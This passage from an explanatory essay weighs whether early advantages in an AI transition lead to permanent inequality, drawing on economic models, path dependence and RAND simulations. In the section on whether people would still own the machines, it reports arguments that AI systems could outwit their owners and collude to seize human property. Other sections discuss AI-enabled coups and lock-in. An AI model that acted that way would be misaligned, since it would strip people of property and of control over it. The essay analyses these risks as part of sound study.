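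Automation would also change what the elite gains from political power. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite profits by holding down wages, which is pointless if it employs nobody. Its main aim would probably be to avoid taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson find that an elite with less to gain from control is less likely to dominate politics, so owners might not think it worth fighting a tax of 1 per cent, but they would have much more reason to fight one of 50 per cent.

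Trammell and Patel argue that power can come from the ability to disrupt as well as to produce. People without jobs could still block roads, damage data centres or refuse to obey the law. Oman's history supports this, since the rebels there won concessions by fighting rather than by withholding work. But the argument fails if automated policing makes disruption as ineffective as striking.

Some evidence suggests that technology can weaken protest. Carvalho cites Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that these purchases helped to suppress it. Human police still had to act on what the systems showed them, so this is only weak evidence that machines could control a whole population. The power to strike could also pass to AI companies. Carvalho warns that if a few firms supplied most of the world's cognitive labour,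 they could halt much of a country's economy by cutting off access.

### Losing control without a seizure of power

Ordinary people could lose their influence without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human needs partly because they need people to function. Each decision to replace people with AI may make sense to whoever makes it, but together these decisions remove that dependence. People often use one institution to correct another, for example by electing a government that regulates companies. This may stop working if all these institutions need people less at the same time.

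Drago and Laine describe how AI could replace a company's staff from the bottom up. Managers first stop hiring junior staff, because AI does their work more cheaply. Later, perhaps after a bad quarter, they start dismissing existing staff, and eventually middle managers too. Finally, the board may replace the executives who made the earlier cuts. Companies that refuse to make these cuts risk losing to competitors that make them.

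Under gradual disempowerment, the owners could lose control too. If AI systems made most decisions and their owners could no longer follow or overrule them, legal ownership might carry little real power. This is a reason to doubt that the richest people at the transition would keep their advantage.

A small group might also seize power deliberately. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that AI could let such a group take over a country without the help that past coups needed from soldiers and officials. Drago and Laine are unsure whether coups would become easier overall. Fewer people would have to agree before an automated army acted, but its software could also limit which orders it obeyed. A coup might not preserve existing fortunes, since its leaders could confiscate them. A slight lead in wealth would matter here mainly if it gave a group control of the most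 important machines.

### Why a settlement might last

Rulers have usually lost power eventually, because they died, their successors changed course, or rivals and foreign enemies defeated them. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that advanced technology could remove most of these causes.

Laws now depend on people to interpret and enforce them, and people change their minds. A dominant state could instead train an AI system to uphold a particular constitution, put it in charge of the police and the army, and store copies in several places so that nobody could destroy it. As later versions learned from experience, the state could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. Countries could enforce treaties in a similar way if they could inspect the goals of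 each other's military AI. All of this would require developers to give an AI system a precise and lasting goal, which they cannot yet do reliably.

Rulers who lived for a very long time would not have to hand power to anyone. MacAskill imagines Stalin making digital copies of himself and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with them. The copies might matter more than the long life. Sandberg's estimate suggests that rivals are usually a greater danger to dictators than ageing, and a government of one person's copies might contain few rivals.

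Rulers might also be able to choose the values of those who come after them. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences are chosen by their makers, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would then not need to spy on the population, because everyone would sincerely support the regime. Even without a dictator, each generation could make the next share its moral views, preventing the changes of opinion that new generations have often brought.

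If defence were much easier than attack, foreign conquest would be less of a threat, and even weak states could keep whatever they held at the start. MacAskill thinks star systems might be this easy to defend, so the first groups to claim them could keep them indefinitely unless they sold them or gave them away. Past defensive advantages, such as castles, lasted only until someone invented a better weapon, but he expects fewer such surprises as technology approaches its limits. Strong defences would also stop a leading group from extending its lead through conquest.

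A regime would not need all these technologies at the start if it could reach MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", where it uses each secure term in power to obtain a longer one. Suppose the first term lasts ten years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and every term carries a 10 per cent risk of losing power. The regime would probably fall within seven terms, but seven full terms would last 1,270 years. If the risk also halved with each term, the regime would have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. A regime could therefore last a very long time with the same risk each term, but it would have to keep reducing that risk to last forever.

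MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that events this century will resolve about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be. The same methods could also preserve a fair settlement, since an AI system could enforce every citizen's right to vote and receive an income as strictly as a ruling family's property rights. L Rudolf L argues that people should therefore secure such guarantees while states still need their work.

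## The case that the advantage will fade or be overturned

Few sceptics deny that some people would enter the transition richer or more powerful than others. They doubt that this advantage would lead to lasting, severe inequality. Some expect markets to stop the gap from widening, some expect the upheaval to ruin today's rich too, and some expect voters to tax the winners. People often treat these as one argument, although they imply different outcomes. A tax would narrow the gap, whereas a confiscation might only transfer the advantage to another group.

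### When saving stops paying

Albrecht accepts that the capital share could rise a long way but doubts that it would approach 100 per cent. It would do so only if machines matched people at every task, leaving people without even a comparative advantage, or if capital accumulated without limit until wages were trivial by comparison.

He analyses the accumulation with ordinary supply and demand. Firms pay less for each additional machine as machines become plentiful. Savers will fund another machine only if its return covers the value the machine loses plus the 3 to 5 per cent a year they want for delaying consumption. Accumulation stops once the next machine would earn less than this.

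Easy substitution puts a floor under the return on capital, but the floor may be lower than the hurdle. In that case, with the production function given earlier and an elasticity *σ* above 1, the capital share settles at

$$\text{capital share} = \left(\frac{r_{\min}}{h}\right)^{\sigma-1}$$

where *r*<sub>min</sub> is the floor and *h* is the hurdle. Suppose the elasticity is 2 and the return can never fall below 15 per cent a year. If the hurdle is 33 per cent, the capital share settles at about 45 per cent. If the hurdle is 20 per cent, it settles at 75. Only if the hurdle is 15 per cent or less does capital grow forever.

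In Albrecht's example, the hurdle is 33 per cent, made up of 3 per cent for impatience and 30 per cent for depreciation. Physical wear might take only 5 per cent off a machine's value each year, but a better model could take off another 20 or 30 per cent.

However, obsolescence is a weaker barrier than this suggests. An old machine loses value because the same money now buys a better one, which earns more per dollar. If a dollar bought a third more machinery every year, and the machines' output kept its value, the floor of 15 per cent would rise above 33 per cent within three years. If progress stopped, so would obsolescence, and the hurdle would drop to about 8 per cent. Albrecht has a stronger argument when he says that consumers might pay very little for the trillionth semiconductor, or that land and energy might run short.

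One group's lead might keep growing even if total capital stopped growing. Albrecht's basic model assumes that all savers want the same return. If most wanted 4 per cent but a few accepted 3, the few would keep buying machines after everyone else had stopped. This would push the return below 4 per cent, and the others would start to spend what they own. Eventually the patient few would hold nearly all the capital. Albrecht allows that people may become more patient as they get richer, in which case wealth itself would widen the gap. But if he is right that the capital share levels off, workers would at least still have a wage to save from.

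### Who would bear a tax on capital

Albrecht also thinks the tax Trammell and Patel recommend would hurt workers for as long as wages mattered. If savers insist on a 4 per cent return after tax, a 50 per cent tax on the net income from capital means that machines must earn 8 per cent before tax. Savers let the stock of machines shrink until the remaining machines earn that much. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so they produce and earn less. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it.

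He adds that workers lose more when machines can easily replace them. Easy replacement does make the stock of machines shrink further, but the fall in wages depends directly on capital's share of income. If machines cost firms 1 per cent more to use, wages fall by about 0.5 per cent when capital earns a third of all income, and by about 2.3 per cent when it earns 70 per cent. The tax would therefore do the most damage to wages late in the transition, when voters might most want it.

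Mowshowitz replies that redistribution can obviously reduce inequality, and suspects that Albrecht is really asking how well workers live. He adds that in an economy that rich, even a very small tax could pay for a lot of consumption. Trammell and Patel concede that taxing capital would slow growth more than it does today, because growth would come from saving, but they would accept slower growth to limit inequality.

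### Work that people want a human to do

Wages could also survive because some customers want a person to do the work. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas calls this part of the economy the "relational sector" and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and the arts. The argument also covers jobs that are only partly relational. In his interview with Patel, he describes a doctor whose patients will still pay to hear the diagnosis from a person after machines have taken over the paperwork and analysis.

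Imas starts with farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things. Imas cites an estimate by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain more than three quarters of such shifts between sectors, and changing prices about a quarter. If AI makes manufactured goods cheap, people will be richer and will spend more on whatever richer people want. Imas expects much of that extra spending to go to human attention, which stays scarce because the number of people is limited.

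Imas supports this with experiments on exclusivity. In one, people bid 44 per cent more for a human-made art print if it was the only copy. For a print made with AI, the premium was 21 per cent. In another, people offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others could not have it. He concludes that people do not easily get enough of what others lack, so this kind of demand can keep growing with income. The bids are good evidence that the preference exists, but much weaker evidence of how large a share of spending it would account for in an economy a hundred times richer.

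In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell notes that rich households spend a larger share of their money on human work than poor ones do, but that this comparison holds the range of goods on sale fixed. In his Forethought essay, he cites research by Joachim Hubmer, who found the same difference between rich and poor American households but also found that the labour share had fallen as the country grew richer, because technology kept providing new uses for capital.

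Imas accepts that the labour share may fall but argues that it will remain substantial. If so, workers would keep receiving part of the owners' income and could save some of it, which would weaken the feedback. How much they receive depends on what owners do with their money. Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial-arts instructors and dancers but leaves most of his wealth in Meta, which uses its profits to build data centres. If owners reinvested 90 per cent of their income and spent half of the rest on human services, workers would receive 5 per cent of that income, and a few star performers might take most of it.

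Another argument that people will keep earning wages does not depend on anyone preferring humans. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind built a tool to illustrate comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Some work would still be worth giving to people because machines' time would be better spent on other work. But *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* reports that Krier accepts this is not enough to ensure that people flourish. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for one cent, an employer who cares only about the result will not pay that person more than a cent for it, so the principle does not guarantee a wage that buys food.

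### Confiscation and new bottlenecks

A shareholder owns part of a company only as long as courts, police and ultimately soldiers enforce the claim. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (Borretti, 2026) imagines a government that changes the owners' names in its database of shares and property titles. In this scenario, the AI system that runs the arms company Raytheon keeps building missiles under a new board of generals and members of Congress. Borretti doubts that anyone would prevent this, because technology executives have no armies and the people they put out of work would be unlikely to defend them.

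A fortune could endanger its owner, because new rulers who are unsure of their position have a reason to seize any wealth that could fund a rival. An elite can also win its struggle with the people below it and still be displaced by military rulers, as Rome's senatorial class was after many free farmers had become dependent on large landowners.

This is a strong reason to doubt that the families who are richest at the transition would stay richest, but it gives little reason to expect equality. If a government forced the richest 1 per cent to exchange fortunes with another 1 per cent, made up of generals and officials, the Gini coefficient would not change, and if a smaller group took the same fortunes, it would rise. The new owners might also be harder to remove, because they would control the army as well as the companies.

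Markets could redistribute wealth without violence. Once AI makes cognitive work cheap, profits may move to whatever AI still needs but cannot easily produce. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) lists the current bottlenecks as grid connections, gas turbines, transformers, water and gallium, a metal of which China refines about 99 per cent. Even if a company makes its own production almost free, the owner of one of these inputs may take the lasting profit.

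The companies behind a new technology have not always captured most of its gains. Astral Codex Ten notes that the computing revolution failed to enrich IBM and the internet failed to enrich Yahoo. Trammell and Patel write that most of the gains from railways went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried. Imas thinks AI could turn out like electricity, whose users received most of the benefit, or like social media, where the platforms kept it. The outcome may depend largely on whether freely available models stay only a few months behind the best ones. If they do, everyone would soon have the same technology.

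All this makes a lead in one kind of asset fragile. That fragility matters less to someone who owns a little of everything, because power stations and chip factories are also capital and they profit whichever is scarce. Scott Alexander's *Open Thread 415* (January 2026) argues that almost anyone can own capital this way. He says the main thing employees of AI companies have that others lack is shares, which others can also buy, though sometimes only indirectly.

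This argument is one of the few that address the initial advantage itself, but it has limits. Trammell and Patel report that 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022 and that about a quarter have no net wealth. Young firms also often do much of their growing before ordinary savers can buy their shares.

The reshuffling might also end. Owners of natural resources now receive about 5 per cent of the world's income, and Trammell and Patel expect that share to stay low for a long time. But they think the share would rise towards 100 per cent if the economy eventually filled the planet with solar panels and robot factories. Whoever owned the land at that point would have a safer position than any industrialist has had, because new companies can undercut a factory owner but can't make more land.

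### Whether people would still own the machines

Trammell and Patel describe machines that outperform people at every kind of work, presumably including investment, litigation and lobbying. Mowshowitz doubts that people could keep control of the wealth these machines produce. To do so, they would have to invest sensibly among minds far more capable than their own, and the law would have to keep protecting their property. He finds it odd that Trammell and Patel assume this legal protection while calling for heavy taxes on wealth, which he regards as a mild way of overriding property rights.

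Mowshowitz argues that AI systems would find it very difficult to do business if they could not legally own property, but that if they could, they would eventually own all the capital. If this took too long, he adds, they might agree among themselves to seize human property while respecting one another's, as people have often seized the property of groups that were rich but powerless.

A comment on Trammell and Patel's essay suggests how people might lose their share even if nobody broke the law. Rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and AI systems would learn about them first, so an investor who tried to own a little of everything would always buy them late.

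Mowshowitz argues that AI systems, rather than a class of people, would hold the growing lead. People might then be fairly equal to one another, but only because none of them owned much. He expects that most small groups of people who somehow kept control of the machines would share some of the wealth, let the Gini coefficient approach 1 and hold on to power. That outcome is very close to the original concern about lasting inequality.

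His objection is strongest for the end of the transition. Before AI systems could outwit their owners, companies would probably spend years using them as tools under ordinary law, and inequality could grow a great deal in that time. A sceptic can hold that either his objection or Albrecht's will prove right, but the two do not reinforce each other. If the capital share stopped at 70 per cent because people were still useful, they would have a better chance of keeping control of their property, whereas if machines made people useless, Albrecht's reassurance about wages would no longer apply.

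Alexander makes a looser version of the point in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), calling rule by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and limitless plenty. For oligarchs to rule, AI would have to be safe enough to leave people alive and obedient enough to serve a few of them, and its benefits would have to stay with those few. He doesn't estimate how likely that is. Companies already try to build AI that obeys its owner, so this outcome may be more likely than he suggests.

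### What voters might do

Alexander's essay on L Rudolf L lists eight ways the prediction of permanent inequality could fail, though he admits that some are closer to science fiction. He takes government intervention most seriously. Governments could require AI systems to obey the state over the companies that made them. Or control of AI might be spread across so many companies and institutions that no group could gather enough power to overthrow the government, much as no group can today. Ordinary politics would then continue, and voters could tax the rich.

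Voters might also be more willing to redistribute wealth than they are now. Trammell and Patel point out that society would no longer need to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work and new businesses. Mowshowitz expects "massive wealth redistribution" if voters keep real control, although he thinks public support for a generous welfare state has recently been shrinking.

Alexander argues that high enough taxes would eventually make everyone equal, because old fortunes would grow more slowly than the economy. This depends on whether people invest or spend the revenue they receive. Suppose capital earns 20 per cent a year, owners reinvest everything, and the government takes a quarter of this income and divides it equally among all citizens. If citizens invest their payments, the economy grows by 20 per cent a year while a large fortune grows by only slightly more than 15 per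 cent. The gap between that fortune and average wealth, as a multiple of average wealth, then halves about every 16 years. If citizens instead spend their payments on needs such as food and housing, total capital also grows by only 15 per cent a year and the fortune keeps its share of it.

Keeping people at today's standard of living would take very little redistribution in a much richer economy. *Open Thread 415* calculates that 0.0001 per cent of wealth would be enough after the economy had grown a millionfold. For comparison, Americans now redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government. Alexander also warns that people in the first industries AI affects may have a very bad time before that growth arrives. His figures are a good argument that mass poverty can be avoided, but they do little to show that the richest would lose their lead, because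 even a transfer of 1 per cent would leave them with the other 99 per cent.

Voters could also decide what the winners are allowed to buy. In the epilogue of the scenario *AI 2040*, some people buy up other people's claims to galaxies and stay permanently richer. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026) objects that this can happen only because the rules let people trade those claims for assets on Earth. If nobody could sell their claim, people who were richer on Earth could not use their wealth to buy more of space. But people who badly needed money could not raise it by selling their claims, so the rule would work best alongside a secure income.

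Taxes and trading rules both depend on voters still controlling the government when these measures are needed. Alexander thinks a post-transition democracy might tax wealth without much prompting, so the main task would be keeping the government democratic until then. He wonders whether anyone is asking the government to check which side AI companies tell their models to take when the company and the state conflict. Models that side with the state would help voters only if voters still controlled it, and the generals Borretti describes would also tell models to side with the state.

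## When a small advantage grows and when it fades

The gap between two groups can widen when the rich earn higher returns, when they buy political influence, and when AI systems speed up their own improvement. It can narrow through copying, taxes, confiscation, and heirs who squander their inheritance. Several of these forces usually act at once, so a lead grows only if the forces widening it are stronger than those narrowing it.

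### The sign of the net feedback

Let *g* be the natural logarithm of one group's wealth divided by the other's. It is zero when the groups are equally rich, and for small leads it is close to the percentage lead. If reinforcing feedback adds a fraction *a* of the gap each year and damping feedback removes a fraction *b*, then

$$g(t) = g(0)\,e^{(a-b)t}$$

Suppose one group is 1 per cent richer than the other, so *g* starts at about 0.01. If reinforcing feedback adds 25 per cent to the gap each year and damping feedback removes 5 per cent, the gap grows by 20 per cent a year. After 20 years of continuous growth, *g* is about 0.55 and the richer group has about 73 per cent more wealth. After 30 years it has about 56 times as much as the other group. If damping feedback instead removes 45 per cent a year, the gap shrinks by 20 per cent a year, and after 20 years the lead is less than 0.02 per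 cent.

The size of the initial lead affects only the timing. A group that started 0.1 per cent ahead would also reach a 73 per cent lead, but about eleven and a half years later.

In the earlier example, the shareholders' wealth always grew 2 percentage points a year faster than the homeowners'. With reinforcing feedback, the difference in growth rates grows with the gap in wealth. The richer group's wealth grows 0.2 points a year faster at first, but 11 points faster by the twentieth year. After five years the lead is still under 3 per cent, so the early years would look harmless.

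A lead can also persist without growing. Suppose better access to private firms adds 0.02 to the gap each year, while damping feedback removes 20 per cent of the gap. The gap settles at 0.1, a lead of about 10.5 per cent, because 20 per cent of 0.1 is 0.02. It stays there until the better access ends, then fades.

### How chance can pick the winner

Much of the theory of small leads comes from research on competing technologies. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more of the lines it connects to use the same gauge. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled how such a market could settle on one technology by chance.

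In the simplest version, half of all customers prefer technology A and half prefer technology B. They arrive in random order, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. At first everyone chooses the one they prefer, so the lead passes back and forth as in a coin-tossing game. But if A gets far enough ahead, its improvements outweigh some customers' preference for B, and everyone chooses A from then on.

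*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* compares this process to gambler's ruin, in which two players bet until one has lost everything. If a lead of ten customers is enough to win the whole market, a technology that is one customer ahead has a 55 per cent chance of winning it, and one that is five ahead has a 75 per cent chance. A small lead therefore improves the odds only slightly, but one technology will eventually gain a decisive lead.

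If each technology became less attractive as it spread, the next customer would choose the other technology once one led by ten. Early luck would then have no lasting effect. The two cases differ only in whether a technology becomes more or less attractive as it spreads. Arthur's customers, their preferences and their random arrivals are the same in both.

Arthur also found that an ordinary tax or subsidy may not reverse the outcome. While the two technologies are level, a small subsidy can decide which one wins. Once A has 10,000 more customers than B, a subsidy for B has to outweigh the value those customers add to A.

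Feedback can also be strong enough to preserve a lead but too weak to enlarge it. Imagine an urn with 51 red balls and 49 blue ones. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, so the chance of adding a red ball always equals the red share. That share eventually settles, in about 95 per cent of repetitions between 41 and 61 per cent, and its average across repetitions stays at 51 per cent. One colour takes over only if its chance of being drawn rises more than in proportion to its share. Fortunes behave like the balls in the original urn when all owners save at the same rate and earn the same return.

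### The dispute over QWERTY

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David used this urn to explain why keyboards still begin with QWERTY. He traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriter jammed when neighbouring typebars rose in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jams, and the arms maker Remington began producing the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival machines with other layouts were about to appear.

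Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers used Remington's layout. Typists then had a reason to learn the layout that most employers owned, and as more typists learned it, employers had more reason to buy it. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the layout of a new machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. By the mid-1890s QWERTY had become the standard. David calls its original lead "quantitatively very slender" and thinks people's expectations that it would become the standard may have helped it do so.

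David also argued that the industry had chosen the wrong keyboard. August Dvorak and a colleague patented a rival layout in the 1930s. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists' faster work repaid the cost of retraining them within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, add that Dvorak, then a naval officer, conducted the 1944 Navy study and wrote the report. In 1956 a government test with 20 typists found no case for switching to his layout.

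Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) separates the modest claim that the past influences the future from the bolder claim that markets get stuck with choices that no longer make sense. Liebowitz and Margolis mainly attack the bolder claim. The concern about classes doesn't depend on that claim, because a small early lead could let one group win whether or not it was worse than the group it beat.

Galbraith and Kay object, more damagingly, that QWERTY succeeded because its design suited early typewriters. Those machines were most likely to jam when a typist struck two letters with adjacent typebars. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, such pairs occur 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. If customers chose QWERTY because it jammed less, its success is weak evidence that luck decided the outcome. But the advantage mattered less once machines changed,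 so it explains QWERTY's early success better than its survival for another century.

The typewriter market also shows that a technology can become permanent without making its first owner permanently dominant. Remington's QWERTY layout locked in, but Remington could not keep competitors from using it. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering it as well. For a class's lead to last as QWERTY has, outsiders would have to be unable to copy the class's assets or buy a share of them.

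### The yard-sale model

Wealth can become extremely concentrated even if nobody has any advantage. In the yard-sale model, people meet in random pairs and toss a fair coin, and the loser pays the winner a fixed fraction of what the poorer of the two owns. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2015) extends this model.

Suppose two people have 100 dollars each and the fraction is 20 per cent. After the first toss they have 120 and 80. The next stake is 20 per cent of 80, or 16 dollars, so if the loser of the first toss wins the second, the two have 104 and 96. Each has won once, but the person who won first is ahead. The poorer person always risks a larger part of their wealth, and a 20 per cent gain does not make up for a 20 per cent loss. If the game continues long enough, one player ends up with almost everything. The same happens in a large population,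 where the Gini coefficient rises towards 1.

The coin is fair, so nobody's expected wealth changes. Someone who starts with 51 per cent of the money therefore has a 51 per cent chance of ending up with all of it. Extreme inequality is certain in this game, but a slight lead barely affects who wins.

Boghosian and colleagues then add a wealth tax, which takes the same fraction of everyone's wealth and divides the proceeds equally, so wealth moves from people above the average to people below it. The tax keeps wealth from concentrating completely, but reducing inequality gets harder as inequality falls. In their model, lowering the Gini coefficient from 0.50 to 0.25 takes about 6.4 times as much redistribution per transaction.

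Finally, they bias the coin towards the richer person. The bias is zero between equals and increases with the difference in wealth, as it might if richer people could afford better lawyers or better information. Let *τ* be the rate of redistribution and *ζ* the strength of the bias, on the same scale. In the long run, the share of wealth held by an oligarch is

$$\text{oligarch's share} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \zeta \le \tau \\[4pt] 1-\dfrac{\tau}{\zeta} & \text{if } \zeta > \tau \end{cases}$$

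Suppose the redistribution rate is 0.20. If the bias is 0.15, wealth remains unequal but there is no oligarch. If the bias is 0.25, the oligarch ends up with 1 − 0.20/0.25, or 20 per cent, of all wealth, and everyone else shares the rest. In a very large population, "the oligarch" means a vanishingly small fraction of the people. Boghosian and colleagues also simulated populations of 64 to 512, treating the richest person as the oligarch, and the results moved closer to the formula as the population grew.

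The outcome depends on how strongly wealth helps people gain more wealth, compared with how strongly the tax pulls everyone back towards the average. The size of anyone's first lead does not appear in the formula. Once the bias crosses the threshold, the oligarch's share grows gradually. If the bias rises from 0.19 to 0.21, the share rises from nothing to about 5 per cent. The change can be sudden with a different kind of bias. An earlier model gave the richer person the same extra chance of winning however small the difference in wealth, and its economy jumped straight to complete oligarchy.

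Boghosian and colleagues suggest that a country with a wealth Gini above 0.6 has probably crossed the threshold unless it redistributes very little. Most countries, including the United States, would meet this test. But the researchers admit that their redistribution rate is hard to relate to real data, and a high Gini can have other causes, such as older people having had longer to save.

The model also has no births, deaths, production, consumption or wages. Total wealth never changes, so people can gain only what others lose, whereas in an automated economy most new wealth would come from investment. If everyone earned and saved a similar wage, those savings would work somewhat like the equal payments from the tax. Losing wages could then act much like cutting redistribution, and might push an economy across the threshold without any increase in the bias.

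### Two blocs competing in AI

A more detailed model, which does include production, comes from the American research organisation RAND. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AI would let one bloc of countries leave another permanently behind. He assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that its owners can control it.

The model follows three gaps between the leader and the follower, all in logarithms: the quality of their AI (*x*), how widely they use it (*z*) and how much hardware they have to run it on (*h*). The income gap is *y*. After the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change at these rates:

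$$\begin{aligned}
\dot{x} &= \lambda_x x + \beta\,\min(z,h)\\
\dot{z} &= \lambda_z z + \rho x - c\,\max(z-h,\,0)\\
\dot{h} &= \lambda_h h + \mu y
\end{aligned}$$

Each *λ* is the effect of a gap on itself, and is negative if the follower tends to catch up. The leader learns from using AI at a rate set by *β*, and better AI spreads further through its economy at a rate set by *ρ*. If the leader tries to use more AI than its hardware can run, *c* determines how much the shortage slows it down. *μ* is how strongly higher income increases investment in hardware.

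When hardware is plentiful and the follower tends to catch up in both technology and use, any lead above zero grows if

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

Suppose both gaps would shrink by 20 per cent a year on their own, so the right-hand side is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and a lead dies out. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps grow by 10 per cent a year, even though neither would grow without the other. This growth can still be slow. A bloc that started 1 per cent ahead in both technology and use would have about 16 per cent more income than the other bloc after 20 years, and about 19 times as much after 50.

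A shortage of hardware slows the leader, but the follower may still fall further behind. The leader can spend its higher income on more data centres, use more AI, learn from it and earn still more. Slow investment in other kinds of capital can delay a widening gap but cannot prevent one when hardware is plentiful.

The gap can also grow because *λ<sub>x</sub>* is positive. In that case, better AI helps the leader develop the next generation so much that the technology gap widens by itself. In the model, the follower could not reverse this even by fully catching up in how widely it uses AI.

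### What the simulations found

Sytsma doesn't know the true values of these parameters, so he drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Other investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but less than hundredfold after 20 years | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years |
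|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

Depending on the head start, the gap closed in 20 to 24 per cent of runs, and the income gap reached a hundredfold in 39 to 62 per cent. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly affected whether the gap closed. This is what one would expect if the feedback determines whether the gap grows or closes and the initial lead affects only the timing. The word "divergence" is too strong for the runs in the fourth column, where the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's after 20 years.

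Many of the head starts were more than slight. With an average draw, the leader's technology would be about 13 per cent better after three months and 2.7 times as good after two years, even before any feedback. So the equations support the claim that a tiny lead can grow, but the simulations mostly cover larger leads.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive *λ<sub>x</sub>*. Investment in hardware was the main cause in 80 of the other 82. The loop between learning and wider use was the main cause in only two, because leaders that started this way usually ran short of hardware and came to depend on investment. Runs with self-reinforcing AI progress took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, and the others took longer.

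### Why the results are not probabilities

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew *λ<sub>x</sub>* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62.5 per cent of draws. A positive value is enough to make the gap widen in this model, so most runs were certain to diverge whatever other values he drew.

About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a negative value. Only 82 of those, or about 5 per cent, reached a hundredfold gap, compared with nearly 80 per cent of the runs with a positive value. The gap closed in slightly more than half of the negative-value runs. If Sytsma had stopped the range at 0.10 and changed nothing else, the gap would have closed in about 42 per cent of all runs instead of 21.

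The top of the range is also uncertain. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software now improves at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, and supposes that automated research would quadruple this rate. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI and that the follower cannot obtain a quarter of the leader's gain. This gives about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.50.

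The calculation appears to give how much faster the leader's technology would improve each year than the follower's, but the model uses the result as the rate at which the gap enlarges itself. These rates are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The model produces less divergence than the calculation implies when the gap is smaller, and more when it is larger. This may make the hundredfold gaps look more common than the underlying estimate justifies.

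Sytsma also assumes that each feedback stays equally strong however wide the gap becomes. But copying might get easier as the follower falls further behind, because there would be more to copy. He notes that the gap could then settle at a very large but finite size. For example, if a gap *g* grew at a rate of 0.2*g* − 0.1*g*², a tiny lead would still grow into a severe and lasting inequality, but it would level off when the leader was about 7.4 times as rich as the follower.

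### Acting early and acting late

Sytsma next tested whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader's income was five times its own. One policy, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and other infrastructure, slowing both its research and its use of AI. The other, ecosystem containment, is meant to stop other countries from adopting the leader's AI. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

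| Policy | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

When AI progress reinforced itself, even strong denial usually only delayed the hundredfold gap, by a little over a year on average. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of these gaps if the follower acted much earlier, but it quickly became less effective the longer the follower waited.

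The policies fail partly because they are small. Strong denial lowers *λ<sub>x</sub>* by only 0.06, so if the starting value is 0.30, the technology gap still reinforces itself. A policy that lowered it by 0.40 might work much better, although it's unclear how a government could do that. The results are better evidence that weak policies fail against strong feedback than that no late policy could succeed.

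Sytsma concludes that a policy's timing matters more than its strength. His results support this best when AI progress reinforces itself. In the other runs, strong denial worked almost equally well across a range of early starting points, and strengthening the policy at the same starting point raised its success rate from 30 to 93 per cent. But there were only about 80 of these runs.

### From countries to classes

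Sytsma does not model how income is divided within each bloc, so a hundredfold gap between blocs could accompany almost any gap between classes. Suppose the leader's average income is 100 times the follower's, but the poorer half of the leader's people receive 1 per cent of its income. The poorer half would average only twice the follower's average income, and the richer half would average 99 times as much as the poorer half. If the leader instead divided its income equally, there would be no income gap between its classes.

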